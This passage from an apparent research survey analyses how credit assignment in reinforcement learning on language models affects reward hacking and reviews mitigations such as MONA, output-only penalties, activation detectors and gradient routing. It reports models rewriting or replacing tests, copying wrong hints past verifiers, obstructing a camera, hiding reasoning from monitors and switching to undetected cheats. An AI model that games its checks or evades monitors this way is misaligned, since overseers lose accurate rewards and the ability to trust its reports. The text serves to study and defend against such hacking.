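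Equal credit with V as the baseline gives the same values on average as exact credit. A response that uses the loophole always passes, so its credit is always +0.63. An honest response gets +0.63 when it passes and −0.37 when it fails, which averages 0.3 × 0.63 − 0.7 × 0.37 = −0.07. The standard deviation of an honest response's credit is 0.46, more than six times the size of its average, whereas exact credit is −0.07 every time.

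With either equal or exact credit, the average push towards the loophole is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.063, by the earlier formula for a two-way choice. Exact credit makes this push only slightly less noisy, because most of the noise comes from whether the model samples the loophole. For a single response, the variance is 0.030 with equal credit and 0.028 with exact credit.

Exact credit removes much more noise at other tokens, because equal credit also reinforces the filler in a successful response. In a hacked response, that filler includes any honest code that would have failed. With less noise, training could take larger steps, so the model could more quickly learn whatever raises the measured reward, whether a loophole or an honest skill.

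A reliable loophole is also easy to find by sampling. Every continuation after it passes, so even four are enough to correctly estimate the success probability as 1. The pivotal token search used for Phi-4 would select the token that starts the loophole, since the jump of 0.63 is well above the earlier example's threshold of 0.2. DPO would then train the model to prefer the loophole.

### When masks and weights change the push

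A mask or weight can strengthen or weaken the push towards the loophole, depending on how uncertain the model is at the choice. The table gives the average push when honest attempts still pass 30% of the time. The mask keeps tokens with an entropy above 0.672, the cutoff for the top fifth in Wang and colleagues' measurements. The last column uses Liu and colleagues' margin rule and assumes that the model is confident about almost all other tokens in the response.

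| Chance of taking the loophole | Token entropy | Equal or exact credit | Entropy mask | Margin weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.069 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.273 |

The mask excludes the choice from the update unless the model takes the loophole about 40% to 60% of the time. This isn't reliable protection, because updates on other tokens can still change the choice through shared parameters. The mask would also slow the learning of a good method that the model rarely tries.

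The margin rule strengthens the push when the choice is close. At an even choice, it multiplies rewards by about 4 and divides penalties by about 4. Attempts that use the loophole receive only rewards, so their average credit rises more than that of honest attempts, and the gap between the two averages grows from 0.70 to 1.09.

### Hacking under equal credit

Models can learn to exploit a flawed check without token-level credit. GRPO reinforces whatever correlates with reward within a group. The models that Singh and colleagues trained with a lenient verifier and equal credit across tokens stopped boxing their answers.

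Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, measured the effect on a task with an exact answer. The prompt gives a rule for turning each digit into a pair of digits, and the model has to convert six digits into twelve. The verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint in which the last two digits are right but at least one of the first ten is wrong, so a model that copies the hint passes with a wrong answer.

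They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mix of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects, then trained it with GRPO on only 320 responses. The table gives results on test prompts, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| accepted by the verifier | 69.5 | 99.4 |
| correct | 30.5 | 2.2 |
| wrong answers among those accepted | 56.2 | 97.8 |

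All five runs moved in the same direction, as did runs that started from a different mix of examples. If the rejected responses were all failed honest attempts, honest attempts passed half the time before GRPO. The exact advantages would then have been about +0.3 for copying the hint and −0.2 for working out the answer, so exact credit would also have favoured copying. But fine-tuning had taught the model to copy hints, and more than half of its accepted answers were already wrong when GRPO started.

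*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour without first teaching the model a shortcut. The model has to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak verifier checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains passes. A strict verifier renames the trains and cars before checking, so a real rule still passes but a list fails.

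Two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were trained identically except for the verifier used for the reward. When the weak verifier supplied the reward, the weak and strict verifiers' scores rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept rising while the strict verifier's leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the strict verifier supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the flawed check caused the shortcut, although the timing could vary between runs.

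Helff and colleagues also tested existing models on 1,000 of these tasks. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models, 458 of 498 shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks, where honest attempts succeed less often and exploiting a loophole therefore helps more. Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, but two Olmo 3 models trained that way took none. A 32-billion-parameter version with longer reinforcement learning took 13, which suggests the amount of training matters.

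### How often the model already tries the loophole

In the worked example, the push is nine times weaker when the model takes the loophole 1% of the time rather than 10%. A loophole that the model never samples gets no reinforcement. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence in *Countdown-Code*, using a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can also pass by changing the puzzle or rewriting the test that checks its solution.

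Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained directly with GRPO. The other six were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, and the reinforcement learning was repeated. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never cheated, so a few bad examples don't always have this effect.

With the total fixed at 2,000 fine-tuning examples, three smaller models started cheating later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did. The examples also influenced how models cheated. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, as in the examples, while a 3B model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target.

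Moya and colleagues derive a condition for wrong answers to become a larger share of accepted ones. Let H be the set of accepted wrong responses, G the correct ones and N the rejected ones, and let s be the gradient of the log-probability of each set. If q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, it grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so hacking can reinforce itself. In simulations that started with two-thirds of responses accepted, correctness rose when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

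These simulations used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not contribute to the decline. Perfect token credit would bring ordinary training closer to this noise-free case without changing the condition under which hacking grows.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a dispute over whether RLVR amplifies hacking or only inherits it from the starting model. One argument for inheritance concerns training with a KL penalty. If r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

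π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

All accepted responses have the same reward, so their probabilities rise by the same factor. In the worked example, the loophole accounts for 0.10/0.37, or 27%, of accepted responses at the start, and would still account for 27% at the optimum, when nearly all responses pass.

This argument assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the model can learn to make its honest attempts succeed. If honest attempts stay at 30%, the model can raise its reward only by taking the loophole more often. Moya and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, which may help explain why the share of wrong answers rose so sharply. Equal and exact credit have the same optimum in any case, so under these assumptions finer credit affects only how quickly training reaches it.

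Finer credit from the same verifier doesn't help identify a hack either. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training, including gradients and probabilities, looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. Token credit estimated from the verifier's rewards would be part of that record. When they gave the model extra information by checking a quarter of its accepted answers, about 72 per run, correctness reached 95.2%.

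### Step-level credit in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao compared coarse and finer credit under a flawed reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models to navigate small text maps. On one map, Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a penalized tile. The training reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while a hidden safety score always includes it.

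Before training, the models scored poorly on both the training reward and the hidden score, with no gap like the one that appeared later. With GRPO, they learned to take the short path. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points on the training reward but only about 25 on the hidden score.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried GiGPO, a method that adds credit for individual moves by comparing what different attempts did from the same position. Training converged on the same unsafe path in the same way. They explain that the models never tried the safe path, so finer credit had nothing to reinforce. If every attempt makes the same move from a position, comparing the attempts gives that move no credit.

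Lack of exploration is probably only part of the reason. The safe path is longer, so it earns less training reward when the supervisor is absent, and exact credit would penalize the model for taking it. In another test, a prompt that encouraged exploration made the model try more paths at first, but the model still settled on the short one.

The comparison is limited because only one of its two maps has a loophole. On the other, Island Navigation, the training reward matches the safety score. A third map, Boat Race, would be a better test of whether finer credit can help. Models trained on that map learned to step back and forth over a rewarded tile, which earned about 22 points, although completing laps can earn about 50. Finer credit might favour laps if the models sampled them, but Çağatan and Zhao used only GRPO on this map.

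### Partial rewards for passed tests

A finer reward scale is different from token-level credit. With partial rewards, a program that passes six of ten tests earns 0.6 of the full reward instead of zero, but every token in the response still gets the same credit.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared the two reward scales in a coding task, with ten runs per setting. The prompt tells Qwen3-4B that a function called `run_tests` will check its solution. If the model defines its own `run_tests`, that function replaces the real tests. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned to replace the tests in every run on the standard problems.

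Hacking took over slightly later with partial rewards than with the all-or-nothing reward, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model discovered the loophole at about the same time, then took longer to adopt it with partial rewards. The first 50 hacks in a run also had a lower average advantage with partial rewards. Hacking eventually became about as common under both.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the advantage fell because partial rewards raise the average reward in a group. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any increase shared by all the failed responses, so the spread of partial rewards matters more than their average. Suppose one response in a group of 16 hacks the tests and the other 15 fail. The hack's advantage is 3.87 whether the other 15 all get zero or all get 0.6, but it falls to 2.0 if seven get 0.6 and eight get zero.

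Problem difficulty had a clearer effect. On easier problems, which the model initially solved 49% of the time, compared with 20% on the harder ones, only 60% of runs learned to hack, and hacking started about 70 steps later. This agrees with the worked example, where the loophole's advantage over honest work shrinks as honest attempts succeed more often. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) similarly attributes test rewriting to models earning too little reward from correct solutions.

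### Shortcuts in video questions

A verifier can also reinforce a shortcut even when every answer it accepts is correct. In *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*, Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with GRPO to answer questions about videos. Some answers are easy to guess from the question alone. To detect guessing, they replaced the key parts of the test videos so that the original answer was wrong and "None of the above" was correct.

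As training continued, the rate at which the model chose the original answer for altered videos moved closer to its accuracy on the unaltered videos. The model also became more certain of its answers, but the video contributed less to that certainty.

Their remedy, BSPO, changes each token's credit by at most 20%. It weights the response's advantage by

w = clip(1 + 0.5 · tanh(±(v − r)), 0.8, 1.2)

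The sign is positive for responses with positive advantage and negative for the rest. The quantity v measures how much the model's prediction at that token changes when a fifth of the video's frames are shuffled, and r measures how much it changes when the prompt includes advice the model wrote after comparing its correct and wrong responses. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average for that response. In a correct response, BSPO therefore favours tokens that depend on the video and already agree with the advice.

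The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six video benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.5 |
| BSPO without the video signal | 66.7 |
| BSPO without the advice signal | 66.7 |
| BSPO | 68.7 |

On the altered videos, BSPO made the model less likely to choose the original answer as training continued, while accuracy on the real videos improved.

The version without the video signal is the closest test of finer credit alone, because it uses only the advice to choose tokens. It was more accurate than GRPO. But Liang and colleagues also measured how much more each update reduced the model's uncertainty with the video than without it, and this version's score fell almost as much as GRPO's. Finer credit therefore improved accuracy without making the model rely much more on the video. The measure is indirect, though, because it tracks the model's confidence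 and not how often it guesses.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare equal and token-level credit in the same model with the same loophole in the final check. The claim that the average updates are equal follows from the mathematics, but the claims about how less noise, masks and weights affect how soon a loophole takes over are still inferences.

Counting generated tokens instead of updates could reverse the result, because estimating credit by sampling continuations allows far fewer updates on the same token budget. With finer credit, a model might come to rely on a loophole after fewer updates but more generated tokens. An experiment would need to report both counts, and to repeat the runs because the onset of hacking varies. Countdown-Code and Wong and colleagues' coding task would both be suitable, since both provide a way to check whether a passing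 solution is correct.

Finer credit might even help honest attempts more than the loophole. In the worked example, equal credit already gives the loophole the right credit every time, while the credit for honest attempts is noisy. An honest solution may also depend on many steps, which finer credit could help the model learn. If honest attempts began to succeed more often before the model came to rely on the loophole, the loophole's advantage would shrink.

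## Can limiting where credit goes prevent reward hacking?

Crediting tokens more precisely for passing the final check doesn't close loopholes in that check. Some methods instead restrict which steps, tokens or parameters a reward can change. They all need information that the reward doesn't contain, such as an overseer's opinion of a plan or a cheating detector's output.

### Rewarding each step only for itself

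Some hacks need preparation. An agent may weaken a check in one step and collect the reward several steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with all the reward that follows it, so it reinforces the preparation too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that link. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

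rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing how the attempt turns out. A step is a whole turn or action, not a token.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn a reward of 1 for being correct, but the code passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds this pass rate to the credit for writing the tests, so easy tests get 2.0 and thorough ones get 1.6. MONA leaves the pass rate out and credits both with 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer easy tests, and a small approval bonus for thoroughness would make it prefer thorough ones.

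Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same rewards for both methods. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Over ten runs, the agent given ordinary training learned to write trivial tests, which earned a high reward, but its code did badly on held-out tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, which may have affected what it explored.

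In a second experiment, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, and cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. MONA's agent scored about as well as possible without nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the score of MONA's agent stayed the same.

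The third experiment used a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can score twice. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one block. With a long enough horizon, it obstructed the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to perform well, but even with heavy noise, some horizons gave good results without hacking.

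MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the coding experiment, the agent could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In most of the mathematics and coding experiments described earlier, the whole response is one step, so MONA would not have closed their loopholes.

The approval also has to be independent of outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a frozen model completed the loan task, nationality influenced the decisions again. A dense reward that estimates the probability of success from continuations, as discussed earlier, forecasts the final reward, so using it as approval would bring back the incentive that MONA removes.

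The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025 and considered better monitoring sufficient for them.

### Keeping an output penalty away from the reasoning

Reward targeting applies a similar restriction within one response. Developers may penalize bad outputs but leave the reasoning unpenalized, so that they can still read it for signs of trouble. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that such a penalty can change the reasoning anyway. If z is the reasoning, y the output and P(y) the penalty, the penalty contributes two terms to the update:

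−E[P(y) · ∇ log π(z | x)] − E[P(y) · ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

The term with π(z | x) makes reasoning less likely if it led to a penalized output. Reward targeting removes this term, so the penalty acts only on output tokens, while the task reward still updates both the reasoning and the output. The method only requires knowing in advance where the reasoning ends.

Removing the term doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because the reasoning and the output share the model's parameters. The paper therefore also tests a separate model for each. The table describes the three settings and gives results averaged over ten runs.

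| Task | Penalized in the output | Effect of the penalty on the reasoning | With both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| submit an answer that is stored in the checking script (Qwen3-8B) | mentioning the script | fewer mentions | mentions return, reward stays high |
| factor the derivative of a polynomial (Qwen-14B) | the expanded derivative | expansion disappears | most of it returns, same reward |
| answer a question with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | mentioning the hint | fewer mentions | mentions return, reward near zero |

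The paper's claim of better monitoring without a loss of performance holds in two of the three settings. On the questions with hints, even one measure lowered the reward. The polynomial task involves no misconduct, so it shows only that penalizing something in the output can remove it from the reasoning.

Reward targeting isn't designed to prevent hacking. In the first and third tasks, the correct answer is random, so the model can get it reliably only from the script or the hint. Its benefit is that a person reading the reasoning can still see where the answer came from.

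### Lowering the reward of suspicious responses

The remaining methods use a detector, and training against any detector risks teaching the model to evade it without giving up the behaviour.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (April 2026) builds its detector from the model's internal activations. It uses pairs of sentences written to differ only in whether the speaker takes a shortcut, none of them about programming. The average difference in activations across 60 such pairs gives a "shortcut direction", and a response's score s measures how far its activations point that way. The paper describes reading s at the last token of the prompt, but that would give every response in a group the same score, so s presumably comes from the response itself.

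The method, advantage modification, compares the scores within a GRPO group:

z = (s − mean of s) / max(standard deviation of s, 0.1)

A response with a below-average score keeps its reward r. For the others, the version that worked best uses

r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards. Every token in a response still gets the same credit, so the honest parts of a hacked program share the penalty.

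With α = 2, what the paper calls a discount makes the reward negative for every response with an above-average score, because σ(z) is above 0.5 for any positive z. A successful hack normally gets a reward of 3.5. At z = 1, this becomes 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6. With α = 1 it would be 0.94, still more than the 0.5 that a failed program gets for compiling. This could be why the hacking rate on Phi-4-mini was 84.0% with α = 1 but only 24.9% with α = 2.

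The models learned to program in an environment that let them rewrite the tests. The table shows the percentage of responses with reward hacking when the models could still rewrite the tests, and the percentage of LeetCode problems they solved when they couldn't.

| Method | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacked | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
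| removing the shortcut direction during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| subtracting α · z from the reward | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| penalty from a judge model | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| multiplying the reward, as above | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

When trained without a loophole, the two models solved 15.2% and 6.8% of problems, so the method recovered most of the lost ability. It also cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B, but between 15% and 25% of responses still contained hacks. The judge model, which read only the text and had a general instruction to look for exploits, came fairly close to these results.

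When training had no loophole, the method barely affected accuracy, with Phi-4-mini solving 15.0%. This is surprising because the formula should also turn rewards negative for many honest responses. It compares each response's score with the others in its group, so it penalizes some responses even when none of them cheats.

### Penalizing the tokens of a hack

A detector that scores individual tokens can direct the penalty more narrowly. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built one for gpt-oss-20b before that model had learned to hack. Another language model wrote texts that used an exploit, texts that considered an exploit but solved the problem honestly, and texts that solved the problem without considering an exploit. They trained the detector on gpt-oss-20b's activations as the model read these texts. The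 detector located the hacking tokens very accurately in a later version of the model that often hacked.

They then repeated the reinforcement learning that had produced the hacking, this time with a separate reward for each token:

token reward = format score + b

The value of b is −4 for tokens the detector flags. For other tokens, it is +4 if the program passes the tests and the response contains fewer than 20 strongly flagged tokens, and 0 otherwise. A token's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

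Suppose that 4 of 16 responses pass honestly, 4 pass by hacking and 8 fail. All 16 have a format score of 1. The detector flags a tenth of the tokens in each hacked response, which is enough for the response to lose its bonus. The credits are then as follows.

| Tokens | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| honest pass | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| hack, flagged | +2.0 | −4.9 |
| hack, not flagged | +2.0 | −0.9 |
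| honest failure | −2.0 | −0.9 |

Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs over 720 updates, twice the original length. On 1,061 held-out problems, models trained with the detector legitimately passed the tests more often than models trained without it, so here the restriction improved task performance. A linear probe, a simpler detector that computes a weighted sum of activations, did about as well.

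These results don't show that the token-level penalty was necessary. A heavily flagged response also loses its reward for passing the tests, which might have been enough on its own, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The hacking rates also count only known exploits in the final code, and the detector was trained on examples of the kinds of exploit the model could use.

The quality of the detector matters. One based on the difference between average activations also flagged ordinary text, and the training run that used it stopped at update 90 after the reward had fallen to zero. Adding the detector's score directly to the training loss was less reliable than changing the reward, and hacking eventually returned in 10 of 12 such runs.

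### Moving flagged behaviour into a removable part

Gradient routing changes where the model learns a behaviour rather than how much reward the behaviour earns. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) freeze the original model and add two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to delete after training. If a monitor flags a response, only the second set learns from it, with a doubled update. Other responses update both sets.

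The GRAFT method also includes some training with the discard set switched off, so that the model still works after that set is removed. In the main experiment, this extra training used programming problems without loopholes.

In a test of GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, the number puzzle that a model can also pass by cheating, the monitor recognized only one kind of cheating, which was replacing the test with one that always passes. With a penalty for flagged responses, the model stopped cheating that way but cheated in another way on about 26% of responses. Other penalty sizes gave similar results.

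With GRAFT, up to 38% of responses involved cheating before Ward and colleagues deleted the discard set. Deleting it cut the rate to 1.6%, below the starting model's 4.7%. On puzzles without a loophole, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 79.2% according to the paper's table, though its text gives the gain as roughly 16 points. When Ward and colleagues trained both sets on every response, deleting one gave similar accuracy but left cheating at about 22%. Routing therefore explains the low rate of cheating but not the gain in accuracy.

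Other kinds of cheating didn't spread during GRAFT training. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model was already getting reward from the detected kind, so the others offered little additional reward.

Penalties did better in Khalifa and colleagues' own experiments with Countdown-Code, where a flat penalty for detected hacks kept hacking below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. Differences in how much the detectors covered probably explain the contrast, since Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail.

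They also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. Penalizing flagged responses, or filtering them out of the update, nearly eliminated the hacks the monitor could recognize but left high rates of the others. GRAFT reduced both kinds. On these tasks, however, the extra training with the discard set switched off also penalized flagged responses, so it still partly trained the model against the monitor. Without that extra training, performance fell almost to zero on two tasks and below the starting model's on a third.

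Models trained with GRAFT often perform worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. Unflagged honest responses update both sets, so part of what the model learns from them may be lost when the discard set is removed. If the model starts hacking on every attempt, it has no honest solutions to learn from, and GRAFT can't correct this because it leaves the reward unchanged. GRAFT also fails if what the discard set learns from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones.

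A much simpler method is to tell the model to exploit loopholes during training and leave out the instruction afterwards. This did as well when only half of the puzzles had a loophole.

### Selecting tokens by effect or by meaning

Most of the earlier methods select tokens by their measured or estimated effect on the reward. This approach needs no description of bad behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish hacks from honest work. MRTPO (Zhai et al.) uses the content of each check to decide which tokens get that check's reward, but it still treats the check's result as correct.

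A detector selects by meaning, so it can turn the credit for a successful hack negative. How large the penalty must be depends on the detector's errors. In the worked example, the loophole always passed and honest attempts passed 30% of the time. Suppose a detector flags hacks with probability d and honest attempts with probability f, and each flag costs p. The average rewards are then 1 − dp and 0.3 − fp, so honesty pays better when

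p · (d − f) > 0.7

The penalty has to exceed 0.875 when d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and 1.75 when d = 0.5. If the detector never flags a kind of hack, no penalty is large enough, which fits the finding that changing the penalty's size didn't help in Countdown-Code.

Selecting tokens by meaning can also penalize the wrong ones. A model that writes "I could overwrite the tests, but I should solve the problem" mentions a hack in order to reject it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what a model expresses and what it relies on. For example, to refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize the harm without producing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training data reflects a similar distinction by including examples of considering and rejecting an exploit.

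None of these experiments combines the two kinds of selection, but they could work together. A search for decisive tokens could pick out a few places in a long response, and a person or a stronger model could then judge whether each one is a hack.
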